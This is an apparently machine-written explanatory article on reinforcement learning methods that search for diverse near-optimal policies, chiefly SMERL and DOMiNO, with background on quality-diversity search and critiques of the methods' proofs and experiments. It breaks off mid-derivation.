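# Searching for Different Reinforcement Learning Policies That Stay Close to Optimal

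## What it means to look for different policies that still score well

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's behavior so that later attempts collect more reward. Training usually produces a single policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

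Many tasks have more than one good solution. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated two-legged figure for standing and obtained ten policies that all scored well. With some policies the figure stood on both legs, with some it stood on one, and with others it spread its legs or stamped. Their method is one of several that deliberately search for such alternatives while trying to keep the reward close to the best known.

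### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might contain the position and speed of every joint, the action might be the force at each joint, and the reward might be forward speed.

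A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Its return measures how much reward it earns. Some researchers define the return as the sum of raw rewards over one attempt, others as the long-run average reward per step, and many as a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. We write v(π) for the return of π and v* for the best return any policy can reach. Nobody knows v* outside toy problems, so experimenters substitute the best return they have reached in training.

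Return compresses a whole way of behaving into one number. A richer description is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. In the discounted case it is

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\bigl[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 p_2(s,a)+\cdots\bigr]$$

where p_t(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Return then becomes a simple weighted sum:

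$$v(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The discounted return times 1 − γ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its share of the visits, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. The factor 1 − γ does not change the ranking of policies. Suppose a task has only three pairs, with rewards 1, 0 and −1. A policy that divides its visits 70, 20 and 10 percent among them earns 0.6. A policy that divides its visits 60, 40 and 0 percent also earns 0.6, but it never visits the pair with the penalty.

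*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric picture of this for problems with finitely many states and actions. The occupancy measures that policies can produce fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Return rises steadily in one direction across the solid, so its maximum lies at a corner, or along a whole edge or face when several policies tie. Requiring at least 90 percent of the best return cuts the solid with a flat plane and keeps the slice where return is highest. Methods that set such a floor look for alternative policies inside that slice.

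Unlike return, the distance between two occupancy measures is not a linear function of either, so a fixed table of rewards cannot represent it. A bonus for being different has to depend on where the other policies go, and if several policies learn at once, the bonus changes during training.

For a robot with dozens of continuous measurements the full occupancy measure is far too large to handle. Most methods work with a summary, the expected features, written ψ. The designer picks a list of measurements φ(s, a), and ψ is their average over the states and actions that the policy visits:

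$$\psi_\pi=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

In experiments on simulated bodies, Zahavy and colleagues used joint positions and velocities as features, and also tried features that a neural network had learned. If φ has a separate on-off indicator for every state-action pair, its average ψ is the occupancy measure itself. Any shorter list of features loses information. For example, a walker that leans left half the time and right half the time has the same average lean as one that stays upright, so if lean were the only feature, the two would have the same ψ.

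### Why a second policy is worth having

The most common argument for learning several policies is that the world may change after training. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forest with several paths through it. An ordinary training algorithm may settle on the shortest path and produce an agent that can take no other. A person who has walked in the forest also remembers longer paths and takes one of them when the shortest is blocked. A set of policies can serve as the same kind of backup, but only if the change leaves at least one of the stored routes usable and the agent can find out which one, normally by trying them.

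Looking for different policies is also useful when nothing changes, because the reward may not determine the behavior. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) treats it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies that visit different states or take different actions. Which of them training produces then depends on details that nobody chose for that purpose. There is good evidence of this in the related case of predictive models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal performance on ordinary test data can behave differently under stress tests, depending on choices as arbitrary as the random seed. Someone who sees only one trained model cannot know what else would have scored as well.

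The same problem arises in engineering design. Ulrich and Thiele (2011), in *Maximizing Population Diversity in Single-Objective Optimization*, describe an engineer who must design a car's electronics under a cost cap. Either a central processor or a processor in each subsystem would work. The engineer would like to see every type of design that meets the cap, because the final choice also depends on how well the design fits the rest of the car family, which the cost function leaves out. Ulrich and Thiele add that a cost function usually rests on a simplified model of the real system, so the best design in the model may not be the best in reality.

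Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy may score higher. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, argue that different local optima in reinforcement learning can correspond to substantially different strategies, so it matters which one training reaches. On this view, searching for different policies is partly a way to escape mediocre solutions, and it may find a better policy than the one it started from.

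### Maximize difference, or maximize reward

Wanting both reward and difference leaves open how to combine them. One formulation maximizes difference and treats reward as a condition:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(\pi_i)\ge \alpha\, v^{*}\ \text{ for every } i$$

The condition is a near-optimality constraint, in which the optimality ratio α is the fraction of the best return that every policy must reach. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) used this form to add policies to a set one at a time. The later method DOMiNO trains the whole set together under the same constraint. SMERL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead requires v(π) ≥ v* − ε, where the slack ε is the number of points a policy may give up, and rewards difference only when the score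 is close to a baseline. With a best return of 100, α = 0.9 and ε = 10 are the same requirement. The ratio fails when the best return is negative. If the best return is −100, α = 0.9 requires a return of −90, which no policy can reach, whereas ε = 10 requires a return of at least −110.

Lowering α allows more policies, so the greatest attainable difference can only increase or stay the same. A training run may still fail to reach it.

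The mirror image maximizes reward and treats difference as the condition. Here the search usually goes one policy at a time. Each policy already found becomes a reference policy, and the k-th policy solves

$$\max_{\pi_k}\ v(\pi_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_k,\pi_j)\ge\delta\ \text{ for every earlier } \pi_j$$

where D measures how different two policies are and δ is the novelty threshold. Reward-switching policy optimization, the method of Zhou and colleagues, follows this pattern of requiring difference first and then maximizing reward.

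The choice between the two formulations depends on what the set of policies is for. A near-optimality constraint keeps every policy good but may produce policies that barely differ, whereas a novelty threshold ensures that the policies differ, at least by the chosen measure, but allows later ones to be poor. Zhou and colleagues object to a reward constraint in games with several players, because different equilibria (situations in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) can have very different payoffs. If one equilibrium has a payoff of 100 and another 60, α = 0.9 excludes the second, although an analyst of the game may need to know about it. The objection is weaker for a robot that needs a backup gait, since a gait that does 60 percent of the job may not be good enough to serve as a backup.

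A third option is to give up on conditions and add the two quantities:

$$\max_{\pi}\ v(\pi)+w\cdot\text{Diversity}$$

The bonus weight w sets how much difference counts relative to reward. Adding a bonus is the easiest version to implement, because any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the sum of reward and bonus. But it doesn't guarantee that the policies will be good or different, and a w that suits one task may be useless for another whose rewards have a different scale. Zhou and colleagues add that a bonus can change the problem so much that training ends at a policy that is not a local optimum of the original task.

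In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues explain that, in general, no fixed w reproduces the solution to the constrained problem. At the weight where reward and bonus balance, a policy that meets the constraint and one that violates it can have the same sum, so maximizing the sum can produce either. They instead use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that rises while a policy violates it and falls while the policy meets it.

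### Four ways of walking to a goal

An invented example shows how the formulations behave. An agent walks to a goal, and two features describe each policy. The route feature is 0 for the direct path and grows with the width of the detour. The arm feature is 0 for a lowered arm and 1 for an arm held high for the whole walk. The difference between two policies is the straight-line distance between their ψ vectors.

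| Policy | Behavior | Return | ψ = (route, arm) | Distance from A | Distance from A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct path, arm down | 100 | (0, 0) | – | 1.00 |
| A′ | direct path, arm raised | 99 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | – |
| B | detour, arm half raised | 92 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | wider detour, arm half raised | 85 | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Suppose α = 0.9 and we want the two most different policies. The floor is 90, so A, A′ and B are eligible. The most distant pair is A and A′, with a distance of 1.0, compared with 0.78 for either pair that contains B. A solver that returns A and A′ has solved the stated problem correctly, but both policies take the same route, so both fail if a tree falls across the direct path. This is degenerate diversity, in which the measured difference is high but the policies offer no real alternative way of doing the task.

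At α = 0.8 the floor drops to 80 and C becomes eligible. The most distant pair is now C and either A or A′, at a distance of 1.03. The looser constraint has produced a real second route, but that route loses 15 points, while B would have been a second route that loses 8.

The other formulations do no better with their second policy. With A as the reference policy and δ = 0.7, all three remaining policies are different enough, so the search takes A′, which has the highest return. It takes B only at the next step, when a new policy must differ from both A and A′. With a threshold just above 1.0, the search takes C as its second policy. With a weighted sum of return and distance from A, the best choice is A while w is below 1, then A′ until w passes roughly 470, and C after that.

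No setting of α, δ or w makes B the second policy beside A, because A′ earns more than B and lies farther from A. The problem comes from the feature list, which makes a raised arm a bigger change than a substantial detour.

### The older root in evolutionary search

The search for good but different solutions began outside reinforcement learning, among researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, randomly alter copies of them and keep the more successful ones. Novelty search changed the criterion of success by rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, with behavior summarized by a few measurements. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) gives as examples a robot's final position in a maze and the share of time each foot touches the ground. Novelty search can find better solutions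 than a direct search for performance on problems where the obvious improvements lead to a dead end.

Quality-diversity search restored performance as a criterion. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes its aim as finding the best solution for every point in a space of behaviors. The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides this space into a grid. It picks a stored solution, alters it, tests the result, and stores the new solution in the cell matching its behavior if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. The resulting map typically contains thousands of solutions. Building it requires a lot of testing, and a usual budget is 20 million trials for about 15,000 gaits of a six-legged robot. A plain grid also becomes unmanageable when behavior is described by many measurements, since 50 measurements with two divisions each make more than 10^15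 cells.

MAP-Elites sets no minimum quality. It keeps the best solution found in each cell, even if that solution is poor. NOAH, an algorithm Ulrich and Thiele published in 2011, is a closer ancestor of the near-optimality constraint. It aims to find n solutions that are as diverse as possible, each with a cost no higher than a barrier v. This is the first formulation above, with cost in place of reward.

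NOAH approaches the barrier by repeating three steps. First, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm improves the population for a set number of generations. NOAH then tightens a provisional bound on cost as far as it can while a required number of solutions still satisfy it, and discards the solutions that don't. Finally, it refills the population and maximizes diversity within the bound until diversity stops growing. The loop ends when the bound reaches v.

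Ulrich and Thiele measure diversity with a formula from ecology. They build a matrix with entries exp(−θ · distance) for every pair of solutions, where θ sets the scale, then invert it and add up the entries of the inverse. For n solutions, the result lies between 1 and n and works as a count of species. For two solutions whose matrix entry is m, it equals 2/(1 + m), which is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. Duplicates therefore add nothing, and moving two already distant solutions farther apart adds very little.

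In Ulrich and Thiele's tests, seeking diversity sometimes hindered the search for good solutions and sometimes seems to have helped it. One test was a logic puzzle with 50 variables and 200 clauses, where the aim was to leave few clauses unsatisfied. Under a lenient barrier of 10, NOAH reached a diversity of 7.0, against 6.2 for the best of the rival evolutionary algorithms. Random sampling also reached almost 7.0 in the 27 of 30 runs in which it met the barrier, so the puzzle was not much of a test at that setting. Under a strict barrier of 2, NOAH succeeded in 22 of 30 runs and each of its evolutionary rivals in at least 28, because NOAH had used many of its trials to increase diversity. On an artificial problem with 100 interacting on-off variables, however, NOAH met the strictest barrier in 10 of 30 runs, and no rival met it in more than one. Diversity seems to have helped NOAH find good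 solutions there. The diversity comparisons somewhat favor NOAH, because its evolutionary rivals keep a varied population only to avoid getting stuck and do not maximize the diversity measure used to score them.

NOAH also designed truss bridges, with the barrier set 20 percent above the cost of the best bridge found by a standard evolutionary algorithm. The bridges within that margin in the standard algorithm's final population were all near-copies of each other. NOAH's bridges look clearly different from each other, though this judgment is based on a few drawings.

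Reinforcement learning inherited the barrier, along with a difficulty that no choice of α removes, which is that an algorithm can only keep the alternatives it finds. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, adopt the α-constrained problem and test DOMiNO on robot tasks such as steering a rod through a maze and pushing a cube. They found that it explored too little, so the set could collapse to a few ways of doing the task. Their method first uses an evolution strategy to search over whole movements, under the same constraint on reward, and then uses the resulting movements as training data for policies that can react to what happens. With equal amounts of practice, and over five random seeds, this method found more diverse solutions than the rival methods on their four tasks without losing reward.

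## SMERL: rewarding difference only when the score is close to a baseline

Kumar and colleagues want an agent that can change paths like the walker in their forest, so they train it in a single environment with SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning). The agent then enters a changed version of that environment, with the same states and actions but different physics or a different reward. It gets a handful of attempts, called episodes, to find a policy that still works, an ability they call few-shot robustness.

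### Latent codes and the discriminator

SMERL keeps all its policies in one neural network, which takes the state and a latent code z as input and outputs an action. In most of the experiments, z is one of five labels, and each label gives one policy. This setup alone doesn't make the network use z, so all five policies could easily behave the same way.

A second network, the discriminator, supplies the pressure to differ. It takes a state and outputs q(z | s), an estimate of the probability that the agent was running code z when it reached that state. It trains as an ordinary classifier on the states the agent visits, with the active code as the correct answer. The agent can then earn a diversity bonus at every step:

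$$b(s,z)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing code z, which SMERL sets to the same value for every code. With five codes, p(z) = 0.2. An untrained discriminator gives every code a probability of about 0.2, so the bonus is about 0. If it gives the active code 0.6, the bonus is 1.10 (in natural logarithms), and at 0.9 it is 1.50. If the state points to the wrong code and the discriminator gives the active code only 0.05, the bonus is −1.39, which lowers the agent's reward.

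In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) had used this bonus as the only reward. Their method, DIAYN, trains without a task, but on a simulated two-legged runner it still produced policies that ran forward and backward at various speeds, did flips and fell over. DIAYN keeps p(z) fixed because an earlier method that learned p(z) soon sampled only a few codes. That method sampled the codes with the most distinctive behavior more often, so those codes also got most of the training.

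The average bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between the state and the code, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Kumar and colleagues target the mutual information between the code and the whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. They state that the sum of the mutual information between each state and the code is a lower bound on it, which can't be true in general. With five codes, the trajectory can carry at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 units of information about the code, while 200 states that each identify the code perfectly add up to about 322. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound, because no single state can carry more information than the trajectory containing it. The error matters little for the algorithm, since dividing by the number of steps only rescales the bonus weight.

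### The switch

SMERL adds the bonus to the task reward, but only for attempts that score well:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+w\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[R\ge R_{\text{baseline}}-\varepsilon\right]\cdot b(s,z)$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, R is the return, w is the bonus weight and ε is the slack. R_baseline comes from an agent that Kumar and colleagues train beforehand on the same task with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward plus a term for acting randomly. SMERL's own training repeats four steps:

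1. Draw a code z at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the episode with π(a | s, z) and add up the task rewards.
3. If the total reaches R_baseline − ε, add the weighted bonus to the reward of every step. Otherwise leave the task reward as it is.
4. Update the policy with SAC on these rewards, and update the discriminator to recognize z from the visited states.

In the changed environment, the agent runs each code for one episode and keeps the code with the highest return.

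The switch only loosely approximates a near-optimality constraint, because policies are allowed to fall below the floor. A policy that does so stops receiving the bonus and trains on the task reward alone, which should bring it back up. The test also uses the return of one episode, so a lucky run can switch the bonus on for a poor policy. The single-episode test is explicit in the reimplementation of SMERL in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022), which stores the whole episode's return with every step and gives the bonus only to steps from episodes above the floor. Two visits to the same state with the same code can therefore receive very different rewards, depending on how the rest of the episode went. SAC's estimates of future reward have no access to that information and can only average over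 the two cases.

### How large the bonus is

The bonus is at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 per step, which it reaches when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct code, so q(z | s) = 1. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) gives the general values for N codes, which are log N for perfect recognition and 0 for uniform guessing. Kumar and colleagues set w = 10 in their main experiments, so a SMERL agent can receive a bonus of up to about 16 per step.

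The paper's three main tasks use simulated bodies. In HalfCheetah-Goal, a two-legged runner must reach a point, and its reward at each step is minus its distance to that point. Walker-Velocity uses a two-legged walker and Hopper-Velocity a one-legged hopper, and both earn reward for moving forward at a target speed. The returns below come from the paper's appendix and are the best training returns among SMERL's five policies.

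| Task | Maximum steps | Best training return | Bonus ceiling per episode at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Goal | 500 | −72.3 | about 8,050 |
| Walker-Velocity | 200 | 894.2 | about 3,220 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 200 | 663.9 | about 3,220 |

On Walker, a slack of 10 percent is about 90 points, less than the full bonus adds in six steps. A policy above the floor can therefore increase its objective by giving up nearly all its slack to become easier to recognize. This agrees with the constrained formulation, in which reward above the floor does not count. But it also makes the bonus nearly the whole objective above the floor, so the kind of difference it rewards matters a great deal.

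### What the discriminator can recognize

A very small difference can earn the full bonus. Suppose five cheetahs run to the goal with the same gait but hold their heads at angles one degree apart. If each holds its angle steadily, the discriminator can learn to identify the code from the head angle, and all five earn close to 1.61 at every step. Five quite different gaits would earn no more, because the bonus depends on how reliably the discriminator identifies the code, not on how far apart the behaviors are.

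Eysenbach and colleagues themselves warned that a slight difference in states can make two policies distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives the example of a robot that signals its code by lifting its arm either 9 or 10 centimeters. It also shows a trained agent that seems to turn clockwise whatever its code. To address this, the paper adds noise to the discriminator's input to hide small differences.

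DIAYN discourages policies that differ only slightly by also maximizing the randomness of each policy's actions. This randomness blurs small differences, so a policy has to move well away from the others to stay recognizable. For small grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the unique optimum divides the states evenly among the policies. SMERL inherits the reward for randomness from SAC, but multiplying the diversity bonus by 10 weakens its effect unless the reward for randomness grows too.

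In larger simulations the evidence is mixed. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves. But when Park, Choi and colleagues trained a version of DIAYN with continuous codes on the ant in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), it learned only to hold different poses in place. They argue that training tends toward whichever maximum is easiest to reach, and that holding various poses is easier than walking in various directions. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) likewise attributes such static behavior to the objective, which gives no incentive to explore further.

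SMERL's task reward rules out standing still on any task that requires movement. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists an external reward as one remedy for DIAYN's tendency to learn policies that avoid each other's states. But the score floor rules out most of the large differences DIAYN finds, such as flipping over or running backward. Among the behaviors that still do the task, a small quirk of posture may be the easiest way to make a policy recognizable.

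### The argument for robustness

Kumar and colleagues support SMERL with a theoretical argument as well as experiments. Ideally the training algorithm would choose a set Π of policies that does as well as possible in the worst changed environment M′:

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \min_{M'}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ v_{M'}(\pi)$$

where v_{M′}(π) is the return of π in M′. The inner maximum reflects the fact that the agent can try its policies and keep the best. Since the agent never sees the changed environments in training, the argument replaces them with something it can find in the training environment, and it does so by way of two sets.

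The environment set contains every changed environment whose best policy has a return within ε of the best in the training environment and produces the same distribution of trajectories in both environments. In the forest, a tree that falls across the shortest path gives such an environment, because the best remaining path is only slightly longer and the tree doesn't affect trajectories along it. The policy set contains every deterministic policy whose return in the training environment is within ε of the best.

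Proposition 1, that the best policy of every environment in the environment set belongs to the policy set, follows directly from the definitions. Proposition 2 is the converse, that every policy in the policy set is the best policy of some environment in the environment set. Kumar and colleagues prove it by altering the transition probabilities, but changing the reward gives a simpler proof. For any policy in the policy set, we can keep the physics the same and set the reward to 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other. The policy is then optimal, and its trajectories don't change because the physics is the same.

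According to Proposition 3, preparing for the worst environment in the environment set is equivalent to an imitation problem in which the set Π must contain, for each near-optimal policy, a policy likely to produce the same trajectories. The proof assumes that Π contains a policy that reproduces those trajectories exactly. If Π is too small for that, the equivalence is doubtful, because a policy that nearly follows a detour around the tree may still walk into it.

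Proposition 4 connects the imitation problem to SMERL's own objective. It explicitly assumes at least as many codes as there are near-optimal deterministic policies, and its proof also relies on deterministic dynamics. The experiments used five or six codes, but near-optimal deterministic policies are numerous. A route with ten junctions and two harmless choices at each has 2^10 = 1,024 of them, and a robot with continuous actions usually has infinitely many.

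With fewer codes, SMERL can keep only some of the near-optimal policies. In a remark after the proof, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which ones to keep requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which SMERL lacks. As long as the discriminator can tell five policies apart, mutual information is the same whether they take different routes through the forest or follow one path with different arm positions. The propositions therefore show why a complete set of near-optimal policies would be robust, but they give little reason to expect robustness from a particular set of five.

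The same-trajectory condition also excludes many realistic changes. An obstacle can satisfy it if some near-optimal policy never touches it. A sudden push on a joint moves the body under any policy, so it changes nearly every trajectory. Kumar and colleagues treat small pushes as satisfying the condition, which can be true only approximately. They expect their assumptions to hold for local changes, such as a few new obstacles in front of a robot, and they say SMERL will not be robust where the assumptions fail.

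### The experiments

The simplest test was a point moving across a 4 × 4 arena from the bottom left corner toward a goal near the top right. SMERL used six codes and a slack of 5 percent of the baseline return. Nearly all of the SAC agent's trajectories followed the straight line, while each SMERL code consistently took its own, visibly different path. The state here is just a position, so the discriminator could only tell codes apart by where the point was. On the simulated bodies, the state also includes joint angles and speeds, which give the discriminator many more ways to tell codes apart.

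For those bodies, Kumar and colleagues trained five codes with a slack of 10 percent and then changed the environment in three ways. They put an obstacle of varying height in the path, pushed on one joint for a few steps early in the episode, or switched off some motors for up to 100 steps. For each method with several policies, they ran every policy once, then ran the best one for five more episodes and reported its average return over those five.

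The comparison included SAC with one policy and SAC with five codes but no bonus. SAC+DIAYN added the bonus to the task reward at all times. RARL (Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) trained one policy against an adversary that pushes on the body, using five times as many training steps as the other methods.

In all nine combinations of body and change, SMERL was at least as robust as both versions of SAC. Its lead over SAC with five codes matters most because it separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of having several policies to choose from. RARL was more robust than single-policy SAC to pushes and motor failures but less robust to obstacles. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tests.

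The results are less clear about the switch. The comparison with SAC+DIAYN isolates its effect, and SAC+DIAYN did better than SMERL on the walker with failing motors and somewhat better on the walker with an obstacle. Elsewhere it was level with SMERL or worse. Small gaps between the curves mean little, because each curve averages three random seeds and its shaded band extends only half a standard deviation each way, which for three seeds is slightly less than one standard error.

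Kumar and colleagues tried four values of w and three of ε, with one seed each, on the cheetah with one obstacle of height 0.2, and used the best combination for everything else. That combination had the largest w (10) and the smallest ε (10 percent) they tried, so better values may lie outside the range. The tuning obstacle also falls within the range of heights in the final test. The walker and hopper are cleaner tests because SMERL was not tuned on them. They chose the weight for SAC+DIAYN, 0.5, in the same way. In a separate check on the cheetah, again with one seed, SMERL's robustness was sensitive to ε.

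### Whether the policies stayed above the floor

The appendix lists the return of each of the five policies for one seed, which helps in checking whether the switch kept them near the baseline. In the unchanged cheetah environment, the returns were −86.3, −87.2, −133.1, −77.0 and −72.3. The tables do not give the SAC baseline. If it was close to the best of these returns, a 10 percent band (based on the size of the return, which is negative here) ends at about −79.5, and three of the five policies fall outside it. Policy 3, at −133.1, could be inside only if the baseline was −121 or worse, well below the other four returns. The walker's weakest policy is borderline, at 793.8 against a best of 894.2, and all five hopper policies are within 10 percent of their best.

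The score of −133.1 may be partly noise. The same policy scored −79.1 with a low obstacle in the way and −71.9 with a slightly higher one. An obstacle is unlikely to help a runner that much, so the score without an obstacle may include an unusually bad run. If so, the other entries may be just as unreliable.

The tables also show how much the choice of policy matters after a change. The second column below gives the result for the policy with the best training return, the one an engineer would deploy if no trials were possible.

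| Test | Best policy in training | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, obstacle 0.5 | −68.5 | −68.5 | −87.3 |
| Cheetah, force 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 | −1238.7 |
| Cheetah, force 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 | −1196.3 |
| Walker, force 50 | 787.6 | 787.6 | 19.4 |
| Walker, obstacle 0.4 | 500.4 | 613.5 | 459.9 |
| Hopper, force 90 | 191.0 | 635.2 | 191.0 |

The hopper results are the strongest evidence for keeping several policies. Under the strongest push listed, the policy that was best in training kept less than a third of its return, while another kept all of its own. The cheetah's obstacle tests show no such benefit, because policy 5 was the best at every height and its return barely changed. Kumar and colleagues tuned the method on this family of tests. At force 500, the cheetah's best policy was policy 3, which appears to have fallen below the minimum return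 in training. With one seed this may be chance, but strictly enforcing that minimum might have excluded the most useful policy in the set.

These numbers somewhat overstate the set's performance, because the best of the five is chosen with hindsight. A real agent chooses after one noisy episode per code. It also has to be able to withstand the failures, which for a physical robot could mean falling four times before it finds the policy that works.

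### Retests by other groups

Chalumeau and colleagues compared SMERL with seven other methods on seven tasks, using five seeds and two hours of computing per run. They kept five codes and the 10 percent slack, and set w between 2 and 4. SMERL's best policy scored higher than that of DIAYN+reward, their name for the sum without the switch, on five of the seven tasks. They also divided the space of behaviors into 1,024 cells and added up the best score found in each cell, a total that reflects both variety and quality. DIAYN+reward had a higher total than SMERL on six of the seven tasks, and about twice SMERL's total on the cheetah.

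The switch seems to have protected the score but reduced variety. It also doesn't help the agent find a good policy in the first place, since the agent earns no bonus while its score is below the floor. That may explain why SMERL's best return was 449, against 942 for DIAYN+reward, on the task in which an ant must get around a trap of three walls.

Most of the evolutionary methods, which descend from MAP-Elites, filled more of the map than any of the reinforcement learning methods on most tasks. That measure favors them because they are designed to collect a large repertoire, and some search the same space of behaviors that the measure uses. A fairer test changed gravity or weakened a leg after training, then used the best policy from each method. For changes of less than 50 percent, the evolutionary methods that also use gradients did about as well as the reinforcement learning methods,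 including SMERL. An evolutionary method did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. Chalumeau and colleagues also trained a controller to combine the learned policies so that a cheetah could jump over hurdles. It succeeded with the policies from DIAYN+reward but failed with those from SMERL.

In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) compared their method with SMERL, using ten seeds. Their method trains one network to match any requested behavior, such as a given share of time on each foot, while maximizing reward. It beat SMERL on a walker with altered friction and on an ant that had to get around a wall. They also tested Reverse SMERL, which Zahavy and colleagues had introduced for comparison with DOMiNO. Reverse SMERL always pays the bonus but pays the task reward only when the return is below the floor, so training no longer pushes a policy to improve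 at the task once its return reaches the floor.

Later work has kept SMERL's shared network more often than its discriminator. Braun and colleagues still feed a code to a single policy network, but they measure diversity as the squared distance from each policy to its nearest neighbor in a space of chosen features. A policy's diversity reward therefore keeps growing as it moves farther from its nearest neighbor, whereas SMERL's bonus stops growing once the discriminator predicts the code with certainty.

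## DOMiNO: maximizing difference under a constraint on reward

SMERL adds its full bonus as soon as a policy's return reaches the floor. DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality) replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a weight that training adjusts separately for each policy, and replaces the discriminator with a distance between expected features. Zahavy and colleagues look for n policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least α times the best return v*.

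DOMiNO trains the first policy in the set on the task reward alone and uses its current return as the estimate of v*. With α = 0.9 and ten policies, each of the other nine must earn at least 90 percent of that return.

### From a distance to a reward

DOMiNO measures how different a set of policies is by the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbor in the space of expected features:

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j\neq i}\ \lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2$$

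Zahavy and colleagues call the nearest-neighbor distance a Hausdorff distance, but in mathematics the Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the closest point of the other.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, so the distance has to become a number for each state and action. DOMiNO gets this number by differentiating. Let j be the policy nearest to policy i. If policy i visits the pair (s, a) slightly more often, by an amount h, its expected features ψ_i shift by h·φ(s, a), because ψ_i is the sum of the features weighted by the visits. For small h, the term ½‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² then changes by h·φ(s, a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j). The value of one more visit is therefore

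$$b_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

and DOMiNO pays this amount as the diversity bonus. Zahavy and colleagues call it a repulsive force.

As an invented example, let the two features be the heights of the left and right foot. Policy i has average heights (0.3, 0.1) and its nearest neighbor has (0.1, 0.1), so the difference is (0.2, 0). A state in which the left foot is at 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.1, regardless of the right foot's height. Policy i earns an average bonus of 0.06 per step and its neighbor would earn 0.02. The gap of 0.04 is the squared distance between their average heights.

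The bonus grows with the distance, so a policy that lifts its left foot slightly higher than its neighbor gains more by lifting it even higher. Five cheetahs that hold their heads one degree apart can earn the full bonus under SMERL, but they would earn almost nothing under DOMiNO unless the designer chose units that make one degree a large number.

DOMiNO's bonus ignores the fact that policy i may be the nearest neighbor of other policies, in which case changing ψ_i also changes their terms in the diversity sum. Ignoring those terms probably helps. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 4 and three policies have averages of 0, 1 and 4. Their diversity is ½(1 + 1 + 9) = 5.5. If the middle policy moved to 0, the diversity would rise to 8, because the third policy would then be 4 away from its nearest neighbor. An even spread at 0, 2 and 4 scores only 6. The bonus pushes the middle policy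 away from 0 and toward the even spread, so training can end at a better set than the one that maximizes the diversity formula. The experiments below use the same formula to score diversity, so a set with a few near-duplicates could in principle still score high.

### A bonus that stops at a chosen distance

The second bonus lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. Zahavy and colleagues took the idea from the van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short range and attract at long range. Let ℓ_i be the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbor and ℓ0 the distance the designer wants. The objective becomes

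$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(0.5\,\ell_i^{2}-0.2\,\frac{\ell_i^{5}}{\ell_0^{3}}\right)$$

The derivative of the expression in brackets with respect to ℓ_i is ℓ_i − ℓ_i⁴/ℓ0³, or ℓ_i multiplied by 1 − (ℓ_i/ℓ0)³. The same step as before then gives the bonus

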